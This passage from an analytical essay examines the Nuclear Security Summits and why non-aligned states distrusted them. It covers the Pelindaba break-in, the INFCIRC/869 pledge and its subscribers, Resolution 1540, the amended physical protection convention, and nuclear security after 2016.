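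The pressure on South Africa was unusually persistent, but other countries received the same request. Nine other states without nuclear weapons, most of them in Europe, had enough HEU for a bomb, and the Center reports that Washington and its allies had asked each of them to reduce or eliminate it. Five, including Canada and Japan, promised at the 2014 summit to cut their holdings.

### The break-in at Pelindaba

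American officials worried about Pelindaba partly because of an attack in November 2007. Shortly after midnight, four armed men cut through the fence, disabled alarms and walked about three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control centre. A second group breached the fence elsewhere.

The supervisor on the rota had wanted to go to a party that night, so a colleague had taken his place. She had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog's barking alerted her fiancé to the intruders, and she telephoned for help as they burst in. They shot him in the chest when he resisted, and then both groups of intruders fled. By 2015 the police had not charged anyone.

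The South African government called the raid a routine burglary. An IAEA team that visited in January 2008 reported "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat", although the agency's rules required South Africa to approve the statement. But an investigator hired by the site's operator thought the raiders had special training and inside help, and were probably after the HEU, according to people familiar with his confidential report who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity.

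The electrical skill and the timing make it hard to believe this was an ordinary burglary. But the raiders never reached the vault, so their target remains uncertain.

Stott and Broodryk argued that IAEA safeguards and round-the-clock video surveillance kept the uranium away from unauthorized people. However, video surveillance cannot stop an armed gang from stealing it.

The negotiations that followed are the closest known example of the conditions non-aligned states feared. South Africa first refused American help with security, and some officials worried that upgrades would take money from other nuclear work. According to the Center, South Africa agreed only after the United States offered $8 million towards the cost and threatened to withhold fuel from the American-built research reactor, which made medical isotopes at a profit.

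A supplier had threatened to cut off South Africa's peaceful nuclear programme over security, but the dispute was between two governments and concerned a raid that took place before the summits. The Center does not date the threat or connect it to any summit commitment, and South Africa agreed to the upgrades.

Gips's account further supports the South African suspicion. He had the impression that no amount of security equipment would have satisfied Washington, because "we wanted that stuff out of everywhere, all over the world". If he was right, South Africa could not have kept its uranium by meeting a higher security standard.

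This attitude could have been sincere. Guards can fail, and only getting rid of the material gives lasting protection against theft. But the United States rejected the same argument when South Africa and the other signatories of "In larger security" applied it to nuclear weapons. Gary Samore, Obama's adviser on nuclear terrorism, told Minty that disarmament was "a fantasy" and that America needed its weapons for its safety. Each government wanted the other to eliminate its material and thought its own was safe enough to keep.

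### Who pays to protect a cancer clinic?

Most developing countries had no HEU to give up, but many had radioactive sources in their hospitals. One common type of cancer machine contains cobalt-60, which emits gamma rays that kill tumour cells. A terrorist could scatter the cobalt with ordinary explosives and contaminate part of a city, though nobody could make a nuclear explosion with it. A hospital therefore needs locks, alarms, reliable staff and somewhere safe to send the cobalt once it is too weak for treatment.

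Nayan wrote shortly before the Seoul summit that many non-aligned countries would need more cancer treatment, and that new restrictions should not become a barrier to opening clinics. He gave India as an example.

Small clinics would find such rules hardest to afford, because much of the cost does not depend on the number of patients. If protecting one machine costs $40,000 a year, a clinic that treats 1,000 patients with it pays $40 per patient, while one that treats 200 pays $200.

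Williams (2014), writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought it "impractical and even irresponsible" for a government facing war, widespread poverty and poor public health to divert money to nuclear security. Yet nearly half of Africa's states were considering nuclear power, and many developing countries already had projects under the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

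She suggested starting from those projects because developing countries knew the agency mainly through them. But the agency's departments worked separately, so a government that trusted the staff who helped its farmers would not automatically trust the staff who advised on guards.

Aid could reduce the burden, and some governments received a good deal of it. The IAEA and the United States helped South Africa secure its stadiums for the 2010 football World Cup, and Egypt agreed a national support plan with the IAEA in 2014. South Africa also provided help. According to Polity, its nuclear corporation collected and stored radioactive sources from across Africa and beyond. This could spare other countries the expense of building their own stores.

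Aid depended on donors' priorities. Egypt and the Group of 77 wanted the IAEA's security work to rely on voluntary contributions, so poor countries had no guaranteed source of help. Wealthy governments worried most about material for bombs. A site such as Pelindaba could attract millions of dollars from Washington, while a clinic with a single cobalt source probably had a much weaker claim to funding.

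For most members of the Movement, cost was probably a more realistic threat than a refused sale or a demand to give up highly enriched uranium, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure. Williams gives no figures, and Nayan warned about future restrictions without describing an actual case of harm, such as a clinic that failed to open.

### Did the summits deny anyone technology?

There is no known case in which a summit commitment caused a state to lose access to nuclear technology. The fuel threat against South Africa comes closest, but it was bilateral and the summits did not require it. In Seoul, Zuma did not name any sale that had been refused, and Egypt did not name one at the 2016 summit or at the IAEA conference that December.

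The commitments gave suppliers little basis for restricting peaceful uses, because they were voluntary and, under the White House's work plan, had to fit each country's own laws. The leaders in Seoul encouraged governments to convert reactors but also allowed for "assured supplies of medical isotopes". South Africa kept its HEU throughout the summit years and was still invited to the summits.

This absence of cases is stronger evidence against some fears than others. A government that lost a reactor contract because of a summit pledge would have had good reason to complain publicly, but a health ministry that dropped a planned clinic because security was too expensive might not have told anyone outside the country. Suppliers can also decide not to make an offer, which leaves the buyer with nothing to protest.

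### "Pretext or leverage"

By March 2013 the Non-Aligned Movement had standard wording for its concern. In a working paper that month, its NPT members insisted that measures to strengthen nuclear safety and security "must not be used as a pretext or leverage" to deny or restrict developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

A supplier uses security as a pretext if its real motive is something else, such as protecting its own industry. It uses security as leverage if it withholds technology to extract a concession, even if it is genuinely worried about theft. The American threat over reactor fuel would count as leverage regardless of what the raiders at Pelindaba wanted.

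Indonesia repeated the formula almost word for word on 4 May 2026, a decade after the last summit, when it delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) at the NPT Review Conference in New York. In the same paragraph, the Movement complained that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted, partly because of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes", but it did not identify a supplier or a sale. It also said that any multilateral rules on nuclear security should come from within the IAEA framework.

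Indonesia did not mention the Nuclear Security Summits in this statement, nor did the Movement when it set out the formula in 2013. The formula also applies to nuclear safety, which many governments were reviewing after Fukushima. It is therefore better evidence of general distrust of new nuclear rules than of a judgement on the summits. Egypt's change from one pretext to another suggests the summits gave an old complaint about export controls a new target.

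The complaint was more than a tactic against Washington. Many non-aligned states supported the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear-armed states reject. Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, argue that the treaty would have been impossible without protection for peaceful uses. Some Western states and campaigners had wanted to ban every use of nuclear technology, but many of their allies in the disarmament campaign from the developing world defended the right to nuclear energy and would not accept a total ban.

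In 2026 the Movement extended the argument to small modular reactors, compact power reactors that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. It asked that their development not create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that could disadvantage developing countries.

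## Could the summits create obligations outside the universal treaties?

The summits created no legal obligations of their own. Herbach (2014) notes in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* that none of their outcomes was legally binding, including the communiqués that every leader accepted. A government that ignored a communiqué might annoy its partners, but it would not be breaking international law.

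The physical protection convention does bind the states that join it. They must protect nuclear material, make its theft a crime, and inform the IAEA of the laws they pass to carry out the treaty. States can neglect binding duties too, and Herbach found that very few had told the agency about their laws.

All this was consistent with the non-aligned critics' fear that a voluntary promise by some governments would gradually become a requirement for everyone.

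### How a pledge can harden

The best test of this fear is a joint statement called "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation", which the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States announced at the Hague summit in March 2014. Thirty-five of the 53 participating countries signed it and made four commitments:

1. to subscribe to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security
2. to "meet the intent" of the agency's more detailed recommendations and its code of conduct on radioactive sources, through national regulations and other measures
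3. to assess their own security, host peer reviews "periodically" and act on what the reviewers recommended
4. to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security were "demonstrably competent"

In October 2014 the Netherlands asked the IAEA to send the statement to all its members, and the agency circulated it as INFCIRC/869. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Dutch used their covering note to encourage every state to meet the intent of the commitments, and any member of the agency could now subscribe. The statement had been made by 35 governments at an invitation-only meeting, and the other members had not negotiated it.

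The signatories took the substance of the pledge from IAEA guidance. This is a good reply to the charge that a private club was writing the rules because, as Herbach points out, the agency's drafting process gives its guidance the backing of an international consensus. But IAEA members had accepted that guidance as optional, as Brazil had insisted in 2010. The 2014 signatories promised to meet its intent, even though they wrote in their introduction that the guidance remained non-binding.

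Guidance can become compulsory through national law. World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security* reported that the signatories would embed the recommendations in their own rules, making them legally binding at the national level. Suppose the guidance recommends that nobody enter a uranium store alone. Once a regulator writes this into a laboratory's licence, the laboratory can lose the licence for breaking the rule, but the state itself still has no obligation to other states.

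Foreign experts can then visit the laboratory and compare its security with the same guidance. They keep their findings confidential, but the signatories promised to host reviews periodically and act on the results. Herbach takes this to mean they should invite the reviewers back to check. NTI's *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869) Guide for Implementation* goes further, suggesting that governments publish an outline of the main findings and include their progress in the reports they must already submit under Resolution 1540 and the convention.

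The last step is an expectation that applies to every country. *Nations at Nuke Security Summit to Strengthen Security Framework* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) quotes the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, calling the provisions the "closest things we have to international standards". Herbach wanted China, India, Pakistan and Russia to join because, he argued, broader support would give the guidelines weight even outside the summits and make it harder for governments to justify a different approach. He was recommending this outcome, but it is very close to what the critics feared.

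### What could stop the process

A pledge can stall at any of these steps. Herbach thought nobody could be sure what "meet the intent" required. With no one monitoring the signatories, a government could declare its existing arrangements good enough and change nothing.

In 2025, the IAEA was revising all four of the main guidance documents behind the pledge, according to WNTI, an association of nuclear transport companies. The signatories named a particular edition of the physical protection recommendations, so it is unclear whether their pledge covers a new one.

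A common practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The signatories had stated that the guidance was not binding, so their conduct is poor evidence that they believed the law required it.

An expectation can still matter without being law. A bank might ask about a country's peer reviews before lending money for a reactor, and a supplier might ask before selling one. However, no government is known to have lost a loan, a sale or foreign aid because it had not joined INFCIRC/869.

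### Who signed the 2014 pledge?

Only six of the 19 Non-Aligned Movement members at the summit signed the 2014 pledge: Algeria, Chile, Morocco, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Of the 34 participating countries outside the movement, 29 signed.

The 13 members that declined to sign were Azerbaijan, Egypt, Gabon, India, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Argentina, Brazil and China, all observers in the Movement, also did not sign. The only other non-signatories at the summit were Russia and Switzerland.

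A missing signature does not prove that a government was suspicious. Gabon may have had little reason to review its nuclear regulations, and Switzerland's absence from the signatories had nothing to do with non-alignment. But 32% of members signed, compared with 85% of the other participants, and that difference is too large to ignore. Many governments were willing to attend a summit and accept its communiqué but not to make a more specific promise.

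Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015, and the first to join outside a summit. China and India joined in mid-2016, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. Switzerland followed in 2020, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014). This brought the total to 39, a little over a fifth of the agency's members.

India's letter is dated 20 June 2016, the week the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Seoul to consider its membership application. India may have hoped that the commitment would help its case. If so, the pledge had gained some value as a credential, which is one way a voluntary promise can put pressure on states that have not made it. The group did not admit India.

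### The precedent of Resolution 1540

Non-aligned states had already seen a small body make rules for everyone. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council issue binding orders. The Council normally uses this power to deal with a particular crisis, such as an invasion, but Resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass and enforce certain laws, with no end date, on a subject that governments usually handle by treaty. Only the Council's 15 members could vote, and the five with a veto were the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

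In the open debate before the vote, several non-aligned governments objected to this method, though not to the aim of keeping weapons from terrorists. India said it would not accept outside prescriptions on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan argued that the Council could not legislate for the world. But Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the final text, as did every other member.

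The sponsors had made the resolution easier to accept by adding an assurance that nothing in it would alter states' rights and duties under the NPT or the responsibilities of the IAEA. The Movement still kept warning the Council against deciding what laws member states must have.

The critics later cooperated a good deal. South Africa, Bolivia and Indonesia have each chaired the committee that oversees the resolution. Chile, Jordan and Morocco signed the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Promoting Full and Universal Implementation* (2014), which supported the resolution on its tenth anniversary. They could cooperate without accepting that the Council had been right to legislate, because the resolution was already law and the committee mostly collects reports and arranges help.

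This cooperation suggests that objections to how a rule was made can fade once governments find the rule tolerable. But it also gave the critics a reason for caution. The Council set up the committee for no more than two years but has since extended its work until 2032.

### Could a voluntary promise fill in a binding rule?

Resolution 1540 could also give voluntary guidance weight in international law. It requires states to have "appropriate effective" physical protection but does not define those words. To show that it has complied, a government needs a standard, and the IAEA's guidance is the obvious choice.

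At the last summit, Indonesia and other governments offered a single reporting form for several nuclear security commitments. The *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* distinguishes the reports that states must submit under Resolution 1540 and the convention from the information they could volunteer about INFCIRC/869. NTI explains that the form was meant to reduce paperwork, which is a burden for a small ministry. Still, a suspicious diplomat might have noticed that legal duties and voluntary promises now appeared on the same form.

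The strongest version of the non-aligned worry is that the Security Council's committee could come to treat INFCIRC/869 as the meaning of "appropriate effective". The pledge would then in practice bind states that had never signed it. There is no sign that the committee has gone that far, and the assurances in the resolution would give governments grounds to resist. But it could happen without bad faith if officials were looking for a convenient standard.

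The dispute over monitoring nuclear facilities, which had seemed to threaten the summit preparations, raised a similar problem. Monitoring would have let other governments decide whether a state had kept its promises. A state can accept a vague commitment if it alone judges whether it has complied, but the same commitment becomes much more demanding when others judge.

The opponents of monitoring largely got their way, since even the peer reviews under INFCIRC/869 took place only when a government invited them.

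### How many outsiders joined?

Several other summit statements became IAEA circulars that any member state could join. If these statements were turning into general rules, states left out of the summits would be expected to have started signing them.

Matchett's two articles differ on whether this happened. In the one for CSIS, Matchett found that only summit participants had signed. In the other, published in October 2018, Matchett wrote that excluded states had signed one of three "major" circulars, but did not name the three. The table shows what the IAEA's records and other subscriber lists now contain for eight of the circulars.

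| Circular | Subject | Excluded states that joined |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/869 | Following IAEA guidance | None |
| INFCIRC/899 | Nuclear Security Contact Group | Luxembourg, Colombia, Slovenia, Qatar |
| INFCIRC/901 | Certified training | None |
| INFCIRC/908 | Insider threats | Slovenia, Slovakia, Paraguay |
| INFCIRC/909 | Transport of nuclear material | None |
| INFCIRC/910 | Radioactive sources | Slovenia, Luxembourg |
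| INFCIRC/912 | Reducing civilian use of HEU | Luxembourg |
| INFCIRC/918 | Nuclear smuggling | Slovenia |

Both articles may have been right when Matchett wrote them. Until March 2017, all the signatories on these lists were summit participants. The first outsider was Luxembourg, whose letter about the Contact Group the IAEA circulated that month, according to the agency's *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016).

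When the article appeared in October 2018, outsiders had also joined the pledges on radioactive sources and smuggling. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 22 March 2017 Received From the Permanent Mission* (2017) shows that Slovenia joined both with one letter that August. Luxembourg's letter on HEU, listed in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 30 January 2017 Received From the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2017), was six months old by then, but the IAEA did not circulate it until two weeks after the article appeared. The count therefore depends on the date and on which three circulars Matchett considered major.

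Neither article understated the problem by much. Only six of the more than 120 excluded states in the IAEA appear in the table. Three of them (Luxembourg, Slovakia and Slovenia) belong to both NATO and the European Union. Of the other three, Colombia and Qatar are members of the Non-Aligned Movement and Paraguay is an observer. None of the five states that objected in Vienna in 2010 to the summits is on any of the lists.

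The Contact Group probably did best because a government that joined could attend its meetings and influence what happened next, whereas INFCIRC/869 mainly brought more work.

### Suspicion or indifference?

The low numbers do not show how many governments objected to the pledges and how many had no use for them. A country with no nuclear material has little reason to sign a statement about transporting it. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 10 January 2017 Received from the Permanent Mission of Japan* (2017) shows that even among the summit participants, only 15 were original signatories of that pledge.

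Radioactive sources offer a better comparison, because hospitals and factories use them almost everywhere. Many countries that were not at the first summit had accepted the IAEA's voluntary code of conduct on these sources. Just two countries from outside that summit joined the summit pledge on the same subject, according to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 30 December 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission of France* (2016). The code was more than a decade older and asked for somewhat different things, so its origin in the IAEA cannot explain the whole gap. But the subject clearly did not put off the countries that had accepted the code.

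There is also some direct evidence of suspicion. Matchett quotes officials who worked on one of the circulars and met "hesitation by some countries" because it came from the summits. When Norway held a conference on reducing the use of HEU in June 2018, it presented the meeting as separate from the summits, partly to avoid criticism. Norway's foreign minister assured potential guests that attending would not commit them to all the principles in the circular.

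Some non-aligned participants became more willing to join. In February 2018 Malaysia signed up to eight of the summit circulars with a single letter, and in 2019 Pakistan joined the Contact Group. Neither had joined INFCIRC/869, so they may have been more comfortable with specific tasks than with a general promise about regulating their nuclear industries.

Indonesia made a similar choice, accepting part of INFCIRC/869 though it had declined to sign the document. It subscribed to the pledge on training in WINS's *Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management* (2016). The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* explains that this pledge grew out of the fourth commitment in INFCIRC/869.

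Some subscribers may also want to add to a pledge that others have already joined. In August 2024, 15 governments endorsed further commitments on insider threats, the danger that a site's own staff will steal material or help someone else to do so. They agreed to do at least one of three things, such as supporting a regional meeting or reporting to a steering committee on how they had used its training materials. The revised text, the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024), lists 35 states as participants in the original pledge, so 20 of them did not endorse the additions. Thailand was the only member of the Non-Aligned Movement to endorse them. The pledge had acquired a working group, a steering committee and a regular symposium, but the more cautious subscribers did not have to accept the new commitments.

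### Indonesia's model laws

Indonesia's own summit initiative, the kit of model legislation it had promoted since 2012, proved more popular. By March 2015, Cann and colleagues reported, more than a dozen countries had asked for a review of their national laws to find gaps the kit could help fill. At that point no new country had joined INFCIRC/869.

A justice ministry with few nuclear lawyers could borrow a clause from the kit, adapt it to its own legal system or leave it out. It didn't have to announce a commitment beforehand or invite foreign experts to check the result.

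Model laws can still spread rules. If ten countries copy the same clause, their laboratories all face the same requirement, which binds them as firmly as one adopted to satisfy INFCIRC/869. The kit was probably less contentious because it was mainly meant to help states carry out treaties they had joined or were free to join. Indonesia's leadership must also have helped, since it made the kit hard to dismiss as an American project.

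### Would treaties have worked better?

The critics preferred treaties because every state can take part in the negotiations and none is bound until it agrees to join. The 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention, which extended it to domestic sites, is a fair test of this preference because it dealt with the same threat as the summits and governments negotiated it through the IAEA years before the first one.

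The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material needed the approval of two-thirds of the convention's parties. It took effect on 8 May 2016, nearly eleven years after they adopted it and five weeks after the last summit.

Neither side had a good record of joining the treaties. Herbach found that eight of the 35 original subscribers to INFCIRC/869 had not joined the amendment, and seven had not joined the separate convention on nuclear terrorism. The United States, which had asked other governments at two summits to ratify the amendment, did not complete its own ratification until July 2015. Six of the states that had called for more attention to disarmament, including Brazil and South Africa, had not ratified the amendment by April 2016. Iran, one of the loudest advocates of rules open to all, had not even joined the original convention.

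Nicaragua's ratification that month completed the two-thirds majority. Six years earlier, in Vienna, Nicaragua had helped lead the opposition to mentioning the Washington summit. This is only one case, but it fits the claim that some critics objected to the forum and not to nuclear security.

The treaty amendment was not much more precise than the INFCIRC/869 pledge. NTI notes that the amendment's fundamental principles resemble the elements of the guidance that INFCIRC/869 subscribers accepted, and that they became mandatory for its parties in May 2016. But parties must apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which leaves almost as much room for interpretation as the pledge to "meet the intent". The amendment also excludes military material and gives nobody the power to inspect a site.

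Herbach thought governments could both follow the guidance and join the treaty. In his view, only a binding treaty lets states hold each other to account, but following the guidance first could make joining easier. The Philippines, for instance, signed the 2014 pledge before it ratified the amendment. The summits also put pressure on governments to ratify, and so probably deserve some credit for the treaty's eventual success.

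The treaty has nevertheless reached many more countries, although a group of willing governments could act much faster. INFCIRC/869 had 35 supporters on its first day and had gained only four more after a decade. The amendment kept gaining parties long after support for the pledge had stalled, and it now has more than 130. At least 75 of them must be states that never attended a summit. The original convention had 162 parties by September 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

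The amended convention also lets its parties meet regularly to discuss the rules. They held their first review conference in Vienna in March and April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. The United States said there that the amended convention was adequate but governments should keep reviewing nuclear security together. Hiroshima for Peace reports that another government opposed both new amendments and broad interpretations of the existing text. A majority of the parties can call another conference from 2027, and Nicaragua will have the same right to attend as the United States.

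## Did the suspicion hold nuclear security back after 2016?

Nuclear security weakened after the last summit, most clearly in countries that had attended the summits. Resentment among the excluded states made some of the follow-up work harder, but it explains only a small part of the decline.

### What the summits achieved

Supporters of the summits often cite the amount of HEU and plutonium that governments removed or destroyed. The US State Department's *The 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) puts it at more than 3.8 tonnes, enough for over 150 weapons. In the same month, Cann and colleagues put it at more than 1.5 tonnes.

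Part of the gap comes from the dates. The State Department counted from Obama's Prague speech in April 2009, a year before the first summit. Cann and colleagues counted from April 2010 to January 2016 and relied mainly on governments' own reports. They probably missed the more than 500 kg that Japan removed from one research site in 2016, a removal the White House called the largest project of its kind in the summit process. Two other official counts fall in between. The White House's *Advancing Global Nuclear Security* (2014) gives nearly 3 tonnes from 27 countries, and the Nuclear Security Summit's *About NSS* gives 3.2 tonnes.

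A much larger reduction took place outside the summits. The State Department separately lists about 138 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons that Russia eliminated under a 1993 purchase agreement with the United States. That is 36 times the 3.8 tonnes, and it was military material, which Brazil and its allies wanted the summits to discuss.

Supporters also cite the number of reactors converted or closed. The White House reported that 24 reactors in 14 countries had either switched from HEU to low-enriched fuel or verifiably shut down. The Nuclear Security Summit website also gives 24, but its total includes isotope plants and covers 15 countries. Neither source separates conversions from closures, so closing an old reactor that nobody needed counts the same as converting a working one.

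Fifteen states opened nuclear security training centres after 2009, according to the White House. They included Algeria, which also signed Brazil's statements on disarmament. The count covers only openings, so it does not show how many guards and regulators the centres trained.

The number of promises kept is even harder to establish. The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) credits the process with more than 935 actions by states. The White House counted about 350 national commitments over the four summits, excluding joint statements. Some promises required no new action. Cann's *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (2012) lists Britain's ratification of the UN convention on nuclear terrorism among the completed commitments of the 2010 summit, although Britain had ratified it in September 2009.

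### What might have happened anyway

Governments were getting rid of bomb material long before 2010. Loukianova writes in *Improving Nuclear Security* (2015) that more than 50 states had over a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 2009, 16 countries and Taiwan gave up all of theirs, about one a year. Cann and colleagues found that the number of holders then fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, about 1.4 a year. There were still 22 in 2023.

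The pace therefore rose somewhat during the summits and dropped sharply afterwards. But most of the easy cases had been dealt with by 2016. Nine of the 22 countries that still hold material have nuclear weapons, and they would not have given up their material because of a summit.

An American programme begun in 2004, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, carried out much of the work. Its targets included returning all spent HEU fuel of Russian origin to Russia by the end of 2010 and speeding up the conversion of 35 more reactors (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). New Paradigms Forum's *Looking Ahead to the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit* warned against giving the first summit too much credit and pointed out that Chile's HEU had left the country before it took place. Cann, by contrast, treats Chile as an important example of a promise fulfilled. Both could be right, because an approaching summit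 can hurry a shipment that leaves before the leaders meet.

The Nuclear Security Summit website lists 12 countries that got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. Three of them (Austria, Libya and Serbia) never attended a summit, so the removal programme could evidently work in countries that were not invited.

Ukraine is the best evidence that the summits made a difference. According to Pomper (2016) in *Nuclear Materials*, the United States had spent nearly two decades trying to remove 234 kg of highly enriched uranium from Ukraine's research reactors. The last obstacles were overcome when Washington made Ukraine's participation in the summits conditional on action. Washington could set this condition only because places were limited, so the exclusivity that outsiders resented helped bring about the removal.

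The White House argued that this progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the pressure of leaders' meetings. Ukraine's case largely supports this modest claim. The summits probably sped up an existing programme and resolved a few deadlocks, but they account for only part of the 3.8 tonnes.

### Four conferences in Vienna

After 2016 the main successor to the summits was the IAEA's series of ministerial conferences on nuclear security, which are open to all the agency's members. Roth, who works on nuclear materials security at NTI, compares the first four conferences in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (2024). The table's 2024 count of ministers comes from the IAEA's *Co-Presidents’ Report* (2024).

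| Year | Ministers | Declaration | Specific commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34 | Agreed by consensus | None in the declaration |
| 2016 | 47 | Agreed by consensus | Some states promised to consolidate or eliminate material and tighten security |
| 2020 | 53 | Agreed by consensus | Fewer than the summits had drawn |
| 2024 | 17 | None | National announcements and a handful of joint initiatives |

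The number of countries taking part did not fall, with 125 represented in 2013 and participants from 142 registered in 2024, but their representatives were less senior. Even if the earlier counts of ministers included deputies, adding the 21 vice-ministers who came in 2024 would bring that year's total to only 38. The United States sent no cabinet member, for the first time in at least a decade.

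The commitments were also less substantial. In 2024 Poland said it would update its assessment of the threats to its planned nuclear plants, and Kazakhstan reported that it had converted a research reactor to low-enriched fuel. Japan announced that it would host a peer review, but Roth found that no other country with weapons-usable material had one scheduled. According to Davenport's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024), an American official said that the United States had helped to dispose of 160 kg of such material abroad since the 2020 conference, or about 40 kg a year. By the State Department's count, the average was over 500 kg a year in the seven years before the last summit.

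### The missing declaration

The 2024 conference was the first of the four to end without an agreed declaration. Iran, which had been among the loudest critics of the summits, blocked it, but the diplomats involved gave a reason other than suspicion of the summits. According to Roth, they said that Iran objected to language promoting gender diversity, which every other country was prepared to accept. Such language had first appeared at the 2020 conference, which did reach consensus.

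Davenport reports that most participating states endorsed the statement that the conference's two presidents issued instead. The statement included a promise that security measures would not hamper cooperation on peaceful uses, which non-aligned governments had wanted for years.

By July 2024, 76 states had joined the statement, according to the list the IAEA circulated. They included 23 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, as well as Brazil, China and Mexico. Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were not on the list, but absence is weak evidence of an objection, because Sweden, which had co-chaired the committee that planned the conference programme, was not on it either.

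Thirty-six of the 76 had never been invited to a summit, while only six excluded states have joined any of the eight summit circulars discussed earlier. This suggests that outsiders cared where a text came from, and that many would support nuclear security if the IAEA asked them to. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because endorsing a general statement takes much less work than joining a pledge on insider threats or transport.

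### A contact group without a leader

The Nuclear Security Contact Group was meant to preserve the sherpas' network. The White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016) names 39 founding governments, although Moretti, in *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*, counts 40. The group's officials were to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, check on promises made at the summits and, if they saw fit, recommend another summit. Any country that accepted the group's aims could join.

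This openness should have answered the complaint about exclusion, but few newcomers joined, and some summit participants also held back. Only nine of the 19 non-aligned participants were founders, and Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa were not among them.

The group's worst problems were internal, because hostile outsiders could not have stopped its 39 governments from finding a chair if those governments had wanted one. By 2020 it was, in Roth's words, "floundering as it searched for new leadership", and in 2025 Holgate called it "moribund".

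Soon after the last summit, Moretti warned that governments might not give the sherpas enough political support without another summit to prepare for. The sherpas had done their work because their leaders would soon meet and want something to announce.

Other plans for the period after 2016 also depended on governments that had attended the summits. India promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, but Roth reports that it never took place. Many of the action plans from the final summit were still incomplete in 2020. Pomper had called those plans vague from the start and thought they committed governments to very little.

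### Norway's conference on highly enriched uranium

Norway's 2018 conference on reducing the use of HEU is a better example of the summits' reputation hindering later work. Norway kept the meeting separate from the summits, Matchett reports, and this probably made it harder to recruit new signatories there for the related circular. But the conference went ahead, so the harm was an awkward separation and perhaps a few lost signatures.

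The later problems with HEU came mostly from countries that had already signed the circular. Twenty-one countries take part in it, and Hiroshima for Peace examined six of them that have HEU. Only Australia and Norway had ever used the agreed form to report on their efforts, and none used it in 2023. Holgate says the remaining holders of civilian HEU seem unwilling or unable to give it up or convert their facilities, for political or technical reasons.

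There was some lasting progress. Holgate adds that all new research reactors now use low-enriched fuel, even though no treaty requires it.

### Where security got worse

The Nuclear Security Index is the most systematic attempt to measure how nuclear security changed after 2016. NTI publishes it with Economist Impact, whose researchers score countries using public information such as laws, regulations and treaty membership. Governments can check the data before publication. The sixth edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), ranks the 22 countries that have at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material separately from those that have less or none.

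In 2023 the median score of the 22 holders fell by 2.5 points, its first fall since the index began in 2012. According to NTI, 11 of them scored lower than in 2020 on international assurances, the steps a government takes to show others that its material is secure. Eight countries had increased their stocks: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Six of the eight had attended the summits.

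Developing countries without such material did better. NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that their median score rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023, their largest increase since the summits ended. This group overlaps heavily, though not exactly, with the excluded members of the Non-Aligned Movement. If resentment had turned these countries against nuclear security itself, their scores should have stagnated or fallen.

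Researchers cannot watch the guards at a weapons plant, so a government that publishes less can lose points on the NTI index even if its security has not changed. NTI is also close to the summits, since its co-chair Ernest Moniz was the American energy secretary during the last two. But this closeness probably makes its finding more credible, because NTI puts much of the blame on governments that took part.

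### The case for blaming exclusion

Matchett makes the fullest case that the guest list damaged later work, arguing that the summits turned a mainly technical subject into a political one in Vienna, so delegates resisted proposals they might otherwise have accepted. The evidence is interviews with American officials and other diplomats, Grossi's remark that the summits were unmentionable, and the small number of outside signatures on the circulars.

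Holgate and two diplomats from other countries told Matchett that the backlash had complicated their work. Holgate's testimony deserves some weight because she ran the summits and had little reason to exaggerate the harm they did. But none of the people Matchett names represented an excluded government. They could describe the objections they met, but were less able to judge whether an objector cared about not being invited or was using the exclusion to attack Washington.

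The signatures are also hard to interpret, since many countries had little use for the pledges. A complication in Vienna does not necessarily mean a loss of security. Matchett does not identify any laboratory that kept its HEU, or any site that went without better locks, because of who was invited to the summits. The article appeared in October 2018, so it does not cover later events.

Holgate put the emphasis elsewhere, writing in 2026 that nuclear security would remain "stuck in bloc politics" as long as non-aligned states saw it as a favour to the West or thought disarmament would remove the terrorist threat. If she is right, inviting everyone in 2010 would have solved only part of the problem, because governments can hold both beliefs whether or not they attend, and Brazil and South Africa attended every summit.

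### Russia's withdrawal

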